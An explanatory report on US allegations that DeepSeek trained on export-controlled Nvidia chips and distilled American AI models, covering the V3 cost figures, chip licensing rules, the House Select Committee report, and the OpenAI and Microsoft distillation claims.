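# Public allegations about DeepSeek's chips and model distillation

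## DeepSeek, US chip controls and model distillation

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models. Its main models are open-weight, so anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. Since January 2025, US lawmakers, officials, AI companies and journalists have publicly accused DeepSeek of training on Nvidia chips that US export controls barred from China, and of copying American models through distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Most of the accusers had no power to punish DeepSeek, so the effect of their accusations depended on how others responded.

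Liang Wenfeng (born 1985), who runs DeepSeek, studied information engineering at Zhejiang University. In February 2016 he and two classmates set up High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund that managed about $10 billion by the end of 2025. Through High-Flyer he built up a large stock of computing hardware, which was later used for AI research. He founded DeepSeek in July 2023, with High-Flyer as its owner and funder. High-Flyer was building computing clusters before DeepSeek existed and before the United States restricted exports of the chips in them.

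DeepSeek drew Washington's attention with two releases. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, came out in December 2024. R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025, and by 27 January DeepSeek's chatbot had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. US policy aimed to prevent this kind of success. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, has repeatedly tightened its rules on advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the goal as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier models need. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that it had trained the model for less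 than $6 million on a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the controls. Either the controls were less effective than their supporters had hoped, or DeepSeek had used something it hadn't disclosed.

### The $5.6 million figure

The cost claim comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its unit is the GPU hour, one chip running for one hour, and the chip is Nvidia's H800. DeepSeek counted 2,664,000 hours for pre-training (the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text), 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant. It then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

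$$2{,}664{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000 = 2{,}788{,}000 \text{ GPU hours}$$

$$2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

DeepSeek ran the job on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Dividing the hours by 2,048 chips and then by 24 gives about 57 days.

The number is plausible for what it covers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a comparable or slightly weaker model that took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chip, about eleven times as many. Most of that gap comes from V3's "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word), while Llama uses all 405 billion. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so Llama should have needed about eleven times as much computation (405 divided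 by 37). This is only a rough check, and every input on the V3 side comes from DeepSeek, but the arithmetic does not require a hidden cluster.

The figure leaves out considerable costs. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which engineers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The figure also omits salaries, data and the purchase of hardware. At $30,000 a chip (an illustrative price, not a reported one), 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the table does not include the cost of training that model. So $5.576 million is roughly what someone who already knew the method would pay to repeat the final run on rented machines. It is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent developing V3, and it does not indicate how many chips the company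 had in total.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as evidence that export controls cannot completely stop a targeted country from building near-frontier models, though it acknowledges that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. It also quotes a remark by Liang that gave supporters of the controls some encouragement. He said that money had never been the difficulty for DeepSeek, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

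### Which chips needed a licence, and from when

The controls began on 26 August 2022, when the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that the requirement also covered any later Nvidia chip that equalled or beat the A100 on both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips.

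That two-part test allowed a chip of any speed as long as its links were slow enough, and Nvidia designed the H800 to pass it. BIS closed this loophole with an October 2023 rule, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* covers along with other changes. Nvidia then released the H20, a much slower chip that met the new limits. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and three months later assured Nvidia that it could resume them, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

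| Nvidia chip | Licence needed for China from | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 26 August 2022 | Generation before Hopper |
| H100 | 26 August 2022 | Hopper; not yet on sale at that date |
| H800 | October–November 2023 | Hopper, with slower links, made for China |
| H20 | April 2025 | Hopper, made for China; US agreed to renewed sales in July 2025 |
| H200 | Launch | Hopper; above the 2022 threshold from the start |
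| Blackwell (B200, GB300) | Launch | Generation after Hopper; also above the 2022 threshold |

A licence requirement is not quite a ban, but for most of this period the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications for the stronger chips under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant refusal. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and less advanced chips to case-by-case review, with conditions. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but they now have a chance of getting one. Data-centre Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed the rule's performance limits and remain under the presumption of denial.

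### Four routes to the same computing power

A Chinese developer can gain access to these chips by buying them before a ban, buying a version the rules permit, obtaining diverted chips, or using them remotely. An accusation that DeepSeek "used restricted chips" could refer to any of these, and their legal status differs greatly.

The licence requirement applies only to shipments from its start date onward, so A100s that reached China before 26 August 2022 got there legally, as did H800s that arrived before the autumn of 2023. DeepSeek was founded only three or four months before the H800 cutoff, though High-Flyer could have bought chips earlier. The 2,048 H800s in the V3 report are therefore not evidence of wrongdoing on their own. The dispute has been over how many other chips DeepSeek had. A committee of the US House of Representatives published its own count in April 2025.

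It was lawful to buy the H800 until autumn 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. Exporters with a licence have been able to sell the H20 lawfully since then, and the H200 since January 2026. Some US politicians thought even these sales were a mistake, but that is a complaint about the rules rather than about DeepSeek.

Diversion, commonly called smuggling, means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which its export was not authorised. It has been illegal throughout. The typical example is a shipment sent to one Asian country that ends up in another. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buying office is. That should have ruled out purchases through a foreign subsidiary.

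The rules became less clear in 2025. In January BIS folded part of this requirement into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Some exporters then asked whether the older requirement was still in force. A year later, BIS said that it was, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) of 31 May 2026. Days after that, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were worried Chinese companies had already used the gap to acquire Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. On BIS's reading, such sales were always unlawful without a licence. Exporters who had relied on the May 2025 announcement would presumably disagree, and BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that, until further notice,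 the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had.

Remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in another country, was lawful for nearly the whole period. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import H100s could rent thousands of them in a third country if the data centre's owner had obtained them legally.

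That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule came into force. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is 12 million in "total processing performance", BIS's standard measure of a chip's power. An H200 rates below 21,000, so a data centre can still offer a Chinese customer more than 570 of them without exceeding the threshold. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also made statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable", so the lawfulness of some past rentals may still be disputed.

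Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (November 2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, and gave overseas data centres as a possible explanation. Even if such traces prove which chip trained a model, they do not show where the chip was. Somebody probably broke the law if it was in China, but quite possibly nobody did if a Chinese company was renting it abroad before the new rule.

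### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student's developer first assembles a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as competition mathematics or programming. It sends these to the teacher, usually through the paid interface that AI companies offer to software developers, and stores the responses. These may contain only final answers. If the teacher also reveals its reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes out on the way to an answer, they are more valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result. The developer normally discards bad examples, for instance by checking the mathematics or running the code.

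The last step is fine-tuning, which means further training of a model that has already gone through pre-training. For each prompt $x$ and each stored answer $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the developer adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

$p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to the next token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. Lowering $L$ makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough varied examples, the student also learns behaviors that carry over to new prompts, such as checking its own work.

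Distillation is a standard technique that developers routinely use on their own models. DeepSeek said it distilled reasoning ability from an R1-series model into V3, transferring what it called R1's "verification and reflection patterns". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours to all of its post-training, including this distillation, or about $10,000 at the assumed price. Training a student model on a teacher's answers can be very cheap compared with building a good teacher, which helps to explain why American companies care so much about the practice.

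Distillation differs from copying a model's weights, the file of trained parameters. Anyone who has the weights has the exact model, but for a closed model, getting them would take a break-in or a disloyal employee. A distiller never sees the weights and gets only an imitation of the behaviour it sampled. It still needs a capable student model to start from, so distillation of this kind could not have replaced the 2.664 million GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for pre-training V3. Distillation also leaves weaker evidence than copying weights. Developers use the formula above to fine-tune on any text, and it doesn't record who wrote the answers. A student may repeat a teacher's characteristic phrases, but it can also pick them up by accident because the web is now full of chatbot output. The teacher company's records of who sent which prompts are better evidence.

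Distilling a rival's model without permission breaches a contract. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies that have accused DeepSeek of doing this, forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Each company must enforce its own terms, by closing accounts or suing.

Export controls apply only if something is exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has taken the position in several advisory opinions, summarised by Wiley, that no export occurs when a company hosts software on a US server and lets foreigners use it remotely, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. A user in Hangzhou who queries a US chatbot receives text, not the model's weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, did create a licence requirement, at least on paper,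 for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but BIS formally removed it in November 2026. The US government would therefore need another way to punish distillation. One candidate is the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which US suppliers may not ship controlled goods without a licence. BIS can add an organisation to it on national-security grounds without proving any breach of the export rules.

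### Exposure and the discloser's dilemma

Exposure here means publicly disclosing conduct that a rival conceals, in order to discourage the rival from continuing it. Disclosing a hidden shipment of Blackwell chips or a network of false accounts on an American AI service would count as exposure. Repeating that DeepSeek used H800s and its own R1 models would not, because DeepSeek published those facts itself.

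Exposure could work in three ways. It could prompt the discloser's own government to act. A congressional committee cannot put a company on the Entity List, but it can make it embarrassing for BIS not to. Exposure could also persuade allies to act, which matters particularly for chips because diverted shipments and rented data centres both depend on third countries. Finally, it could directly change DeepSeek's conduct, if the company came to fear losing customers, suppliers or its reputation more than it valued the chips or the data.

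The effects of a public accusation are easy to misread. If DeepSeek stopped querying an American model after being accused, it might be because the American company had closed DeepSeek's accounts, perhaps without telling anyone. An accused company may also hide the same conduct better, which can look like compliance from outside.

Disclosure can also harm the discloser. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations of international rules, but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. The evidence most likely to persuade a sceptic often reveals the most about its origin. If a state publishes an intercepted message, for example, the sender can learn which line is being tapped. Carnegie and Carson's later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument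 to commercially sensitive information held by firms. They weigh the "incrimination benefits" of disclosure against its "adaptation costs", the losses that follow when others adjust to what they have learned.

Someone disclosing intelligence can sometimes protect one source by showing evidence from another. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, confront the Soviet Union there with photographs from U-2 spy planes. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls that the world learned only later that Washington and London had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. The photographs were convincing without him, but few accusers have a second source that good.

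The dilemma applies to both accusations against DeepSeek. An official who published the serial numbers of diverted chips, or the name of the warehouse, might identify the informant who supplied them. An AI company that explained how it recognised a distillation campaign would show future distillers what to avoid. Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can receive sensitive evidence and act on it without releasing it. No such body polices AI chips or model outputs. An accuser can go privately to BIS or to an allied government, but this makes the effects of publicity harder to judge, because an enforcement action that follows a public accusation may be based on an earlier private one.

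Thin public evidence is hard to interpret because an accuser who discloses little may be protecting a source or may have little evidence. Criminal cases are a partial exception, since prosecutors who take a smuggling charge to trial have to present their evidence in court, where the defence can challenge it.

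## The House Select Committee report of April 2025

The first detailed official case against DeepSeek came from the Select Committee on China, which the US House of Representatives set up to study strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. On 16 April 2025 its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. In its executive summary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) listed four findings:

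1. DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company.
2. DeepSeek covertly alters its chatbot's answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
3. It is "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to copy leading American models.
4. DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on Nvidia chips, and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that exporters may not currently send to China without a licence.

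The committee made two recommendations. The first, which it broke into ten specific proposals, was to expand export controls, enforce them better and address the risks of Chinese AI models. The second was to prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI, mainly by having US agencies track Chinese progress more closely.

### Where the evidence came from

Most of the evidence was already public. Only three of the report's 43 endnotes cite unpublished documents in the committee's files. Two of these cite Chinese corporate filings, and one cites a letter from OpenAI. The other endnotes mostly cite news stories, company blogs, think-tank articles and public records.

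The committee based its finding about user data on DeepSeek's privacy policy, which states that the company stores the data in China, and on research by Feroot Security, a cybersecurity company. Feroot had found links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, in the code of DeepSeek's login page, which the press had reported in February. The committee acknowledged that the extent of any transmission to China Mobile "remains unconfirmed". Its finding on censorship relied on a test by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, and on side-by-side comparisons in *Wired*.

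The committee did more of its own work on distillation. It met with American AI companies, whose unnamed leaders expressed "high confidence" that DeepSeek had copied their models, and it obtained a written account from OpenAI. It also stated, without citing a source, that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels. This claim may well have come from the same meetings, but readers had no way to check.

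The committee's clearest original contribution is a set of corporate filings showing that a partnership in Ningbo formally owns 99% of DeepSeek and that Liang Wenfeng controls the partnership. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, is therefore legally separate from DeepSeek, but the committee argued that the two companies work as one, citing shared computers and $420 million of initial funding. The committee's evidence of state ties was weaker. It included DeepSeek's location in a subsidised technology corridor and the military research of an academic who had taught Liang.

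The committee based its chip finding on Nvidia's public accounts, press reports about smuggling and an outside estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock. It had no inside source for the finding.

### Sorting the 60,000 chips

The estimate came from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote on 31 January that High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021 and that DeepSeek now had "access to" around 50,000 Hopper chips. They estimated that about 10,000 of these were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. That leaves some 30,000 H20s, the number the committee used. SemiAnalysis also reported further H20 orders. The committee gave the total as "at least 60,000".

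Whether an exporter could lawfully send these chips to China depended on the type and the date.

| Chip | Estimated number | Lawful to ship to China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes; High-Flyer bought them in 2021, before the August 2022 requirement |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No; the requirement came before the chip went on sale |

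On this estimate, DeepSeek could have obtained 50,000 of the 60,000 chips lawfully. Only the H100s, about 17% of the total, would have had to be diverted to reach China. *DeepSeek*, a summary of the SemiAnalysis figures by the German technology site Heise, attributes the H100s to the "gray market".

A count of chips understates how much the H100s matter, because the H20 is so much slower. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, an A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second, an H100 or H800 about 989 trillion, and an H20 about 148 trillion. The H100s' share of the stock's raw computing power is then

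$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 989}{10{,}000 \times (312 + 989 + 989) + 30{,}000 \times 148} \approx 36\%$$

If the estimate is right, just over a third of the computing power may have come from diverted chips. That would be a serious breach of the export controls, though much smaller than one might assume from the figure of 60,000 chips.

If DeepSeek bought all its H800s after the autumn 2023 cutoff, as many as 20,000 chips would need an unlawful explanation. The number could also be zero. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to the chips, not that it owned them, and described them as spread to some extent across different places. DeepSeek could lawfully have rented H100s abroad, and until 17 November 2023 a foreign subsidiary could have bought them for use outside China. These explanations seem less likely for all 10,000, since SemiAnalysis also reported that DeepSeek mostly runs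 its own data centres.

The estimate is hard to check. SemiAnalysis introduced the Hopper numbers with "we believe" and referred readers to its Accelerator Model, a product it sells, for more detail. The A100 number is better supported. The committee cited a 2024 engineering paper on the companies' Fire-Flyer cluster, which had 10,000 A100s. No comparable document supported the H100 number, which matters most. DeepSeek's published account of training V3 involves only 2,048 H800s, so it doesn't establish whether the company had H100s.

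Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, had made the much more damaging claim to CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which no exporter could have sent to China without a licence. Heise suggests that Wang had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper family, and SemiAnalysis rejected the 50,000 figure for H100s. The committee sensibly used the breakdown by type instead. But it described "tens of thousands" of the chips as "currently restricted", which applies the law of April 2025 rather than the law at the time of purchase. By that standard, the A100s from 2021 count against DeepSeek, and so would the H20s, because a new licence requirement for them had become public the day before the report.

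SemiAnalysis attributed the size of DeepSeek's chip stock to "the lag in export controls", which had let Chinese companies buy good chips in the gaps between one rule and the next. The committee criticised Nvidia for designing chips to fit the rules, but that criticism supports changing the rules and doesn't show that DeepSeek broke them.

### What the press release did to the hedges

The report's verbs are fairly careful, more so than those in the accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

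| Subject | Report | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek "has at least 60,000 Nvidia chips" | "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement" |
| Distillation | "highly likely" | "trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models" |
| Censorship | Altered or suppressed answers in 85% of cases on politically sensitive topics | "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated" |
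| Nvidia's chip for China | A response to the 2022 controls | A way to exploit loopholes "after October 2023 restrictions" |

The change to the chip claim is the most important. SemiAnalysis had described a stock of hardware that High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared for trading, research, training and serving users. The press release described all of it as hardware for developing DeepSeek's model. A heading called the procurement illicit, but the text below it said only that DeepSeek "may" have got around the controls. The press release also omitted which responses the 85% censorship figure covers, which do not include answers to ordinary requests such as help with a spreadsheet.

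The press release also accused Nvidia of "Corporate Complicity". The Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published a version that kept the figure of 60,000 chips but left out that accusation, which suggests that the two parties agreed more about DeepSeek than about Nvidia.

The committee stated its claims even more strongly in later letters, and someone who read only those letters would think it had proved them. In a July 2025 letter opposing renewed H20 sales, the House Select Committee on China (2025) told the Commerce Department that its April report had "detailed" how H20 chips "directly enabled" the R1 model. The April report lists 30,000 H20s among DeepSeek's chips and recommends controlling them, but it doesn't connect them to R1. By January 2026, Moolenaar was writing that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property" and "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export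 to China", and citing the report for both claims.

### The letter to Nvidia

On the day of the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, quotes them as reasoning that DeepSeek's success "suggests that loopholes or indirect channels may still exist". This inference is weak, because DeepSeek could also have succeeded through good engineering on lawful chips, but it was a reasonable basis for asking a supplier for its records.

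The lawmakers' main request was for a list of customers in 11 Asian countries (China and the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc) that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia had until 30 April to respond, according to Claims Journal (2025), which carried Bloomberg's report on the request. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* adds that the lawmakers wanted each customer's name, the types and quantities of chips, the dates, the end user and the stated final destination. They also asked for all of Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek and for its contracts with Chinese organisations under US restrictions.

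A list like that could have helped investigators find diverted chips. They could have checked whether the chips were at each stated destination and followed up with any buyer whose chips were missing.

The committee was particularly interested in Singapore. Its report showed that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 25% in January 2022, while Singapore's rose from under 5% to overtake China's. Yet shipments that physically went to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of revenue. The committee wrote that this "raises questions" about diversion.

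Nvidia told reporters that its Singapore revenue figure "indicates the billing address, often for subsidiaries of our U.S. customers", and that the chips went elsewhere, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". It denied wrongdoing and said it followed the government's directions "to the letter".

Nvidia's answer explains the gap between revenue and shipments about as well as smuggling does, because an American company that pays through a Singapore office for servers in Texas would produce the same pattern. But the answer covers only the first delivery. In a typical diversion, the first delivery looks legitimate and someone moves the chips later, perhaps without Nvidia knowing. To find out whether that had happened, the committee needed the end-user records it had asked for.

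The committee also pointed to criminal charges in Singapore, which it presented as a case about illegal exports of chips to DeepSeek. The Reuters headline cited in the report's endnotes was more cautious, stating that Singapore had charged three people with fraud in a case the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The report noted that the arrests came "immediately after" a January letter in which the committee had urged strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless they cracked down on transshipment. The timing does not show that the letter prompted the arrests, since police raided 22 locations and often prepare for some time before an operation of that size.

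### Nvidia's records and the January 2026 letter

Nvidia did produce documents, and on 28 January 2026 Moolenaar described some of them in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This time he signed alone. In the letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) disclosed that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. Nellis (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, that the records covered Nvidia's activities in 2024.

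Moolenaar quoted a passage crediting the efficiency gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and another stating that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". He concluded that Nvidia's help had let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of weakened chips, undermining the purpose of the controls.

The quotations support less than that, because both phrases also appear, word for word, in the technical report on V3 that DeepSeek published in December 2024. Nvidia's staff may have been passing on DeepSeek's account of its own work. The figure of 2.788 million hours in Nvidia's files probably came from DeepSeek too, rather than from an independent check. The records do seem to establish that Nvidia gave technical support, which Nvidia did not dispute in its reply to Reuters, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement came from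 Nvidia.

Other records showed that Nvidia had proposed to offer DeepSeek as a "NIM", a ready-made package that lets businesses run a model on Nvidia hardware, and had used R1 to automatically write some of the low-level code that runs on its chips. Nvidia needed no special access for either, since DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Moolenaar objected that offering the package would spread a Chinese model around the world.

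The letter contains no new evidence of diversion. Nine months after the committee asked for the customer list, Moolenaar cited no customer from it and identified no smuggled shipment. The committee may have withheld such evidence, perhaps to protect an investigation. The disclosures from Nvidia's files described engineers helping a customer use H800s, which Nvidia had sold lawfully in China. Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the export rules.

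Moolenaar also acknowledged that at the time DeepSeek was on no US blacklist, nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor, and Nvidia had treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". He argued that its "true nature" became clear only later, citing the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, which in October 2025 cited procurement records showing Chinese military bodies adopting DeepSeek's models. Nvidia answered that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology.

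The April 2025 report had suggested that DeepSeek obtained chips it should not have had. Moolenaar was now arguing that even lawful sales to apparently civilian Chinese companies end up helping the military, because Chinese policy removes the distinction between the two. His new target was the rule of 15 January 2026, which gave exporters a chance of licences for the H200 but required them to certify that the chips would not serve military users. He thought the DeepSeek case showed that no exporter could know this. His argument has a gap because DeepSeek gives its models away. The Chinese military could download them even if it had never dealt with DeepSeek, and certifying who uses the chips would not prevent this.

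He asked Commerce for two things and requested a briefing by 13 February:

- guidance on the H200 rule strict enough to keep prohibited users from this kind of access, "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports" to China altogether
- a proposed rule on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States, from the Commerce office that handles risks in foreign technology

For the second request, he cited tests by the security firm CrowdStrike. The firm had found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike couldn't determine why.

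### From the recommendations to law

The report's proposal to ban federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models, the tenth under its first recommendation, advanced furthest and is most clearly linked to later action. In June 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi backed the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that would impose such a ban with exceptions for research, testing and national security. The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act' to block Chinese-Controlled AI* reported that the announcement cited the April recommendation. This is good evidence that the report led to the bill, although those citing the report had also released it.

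Congress had still not passed the bill in October 2026, which is common for AI legislation. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, listed only one as enacted, and it concerned intimate images published without consent. More AI policy becomes law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, contained two bans on DeepSeek.

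The first applies to the Pentagon. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an archive copy of the text, gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have DeepSeek's AI removed from the department's systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. For AI from other Chinese companies, the Secretary need only "consider" a similar exclusion, so the section is much narrower than the general ban the committee wanted. It does cover AI from High-Flyer, anything High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, and companies in which it holds at least 20%. This matches the committee's argument that DeepSeek and High-Flyer work as one, but SemiAnalysis and others had already described the link, and the section doesn't mention the report.

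The second ban covers the intelligence agencies. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, it requires the Director of National Intelligence to draw up initial standards within 60 days. These must require the removal of DeepSeek from the agencies' systems (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

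Civilian agencies were the last to be restricted. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This matters because DeepSeek's model is open-weight, so an agency could be running it inside another company's software without dealing with DeepSeek. Agencies may request exceptions.

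DHS acted under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, after a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that assesses such risks. It cited that recommendation and "affiliated evidence" as its basis, rather than anything from Congress. DHS did not make the order public for almost three months. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the disclosure to 19 October. Moolenaar welcomed the order the same day in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). He mentioned his committee's investigation but did not claim that it had caused the order.

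The report probably wasn't the only cause of any of these bans. It cites a February 2025 list of governments and agencies that had already banned DeepSeek's products, mostly out of concern for their data. The committee added a bipartisan recommendation, and Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi kept pressing for bans. The bans also address the report's findings on data and censorship, where DeepSeek's conduct was largely visible to anyone who used the chatbot or read its privacy policy. They don't restrict DeepSeek's access to chips or American models, and because DeepSeek gives its models away, it presumably loses little from a ban on federal purchases.

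Other parts of the same NDAA resemble the committee's proposals. The committee wanted security standards to protect American models from theft and distillation, and the law requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The committee also wanted closer monitoring of Chinese progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes a new Pentagon steering committee that will assess rivals' progress towards AGI and report to Congress by the beginning of 2027. Many others in Washington were asking for both measures, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the House committee influenced the law.

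The report's effect on chip controls is even harder to find. The committee asked for controls on the H20, but the government had already imposed a licence requirement before the report came out, and three months later it agreed to let sales resume, over the committee's objections. The committee also asked for controls on remote access, and the BIS rule on this that Wiley and Morrison Foerster describe took effect on 19 November 2026, 19 months after the report.

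## The distillation allegations by OpenAI and Anthropic

The Select Committee had relied on an outside estimate for its chip finding. OpenAI and Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek of distillation, had their own records of who had sent prompts to their models. Between January 2025 and February 2026, they described some of their findings in public statements and in two documents for the committee, but they released almost none of the records.

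### Microsoft's warning and OpenAI's first statement

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, seems to have noticed the activity first. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), published nine days after R1 came out, in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, its paid interface for software developers. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft told OpenAI. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the activity could breach OpenAI's terms of service or be an attempt to get around its limits on how much data a customer may take.

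OpenAI said publicly that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more when it knew more. investingLive's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025) reports that OpenAI also told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence of distillation, but would not give details. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a stronger claim. He told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but didn't say what the evidence was.

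At this stage nobody had published the number of accounts, the volume of data or the grounds for linking the accounts to DeepSeek. Heavy use of an API is weak evidence of distillation, since a company might send millions of prompts to run a product or to compare a rival's model with its own. The dates are consistent with the allegation, because DeepSeek could have used data from autumn 2024 to train R1.

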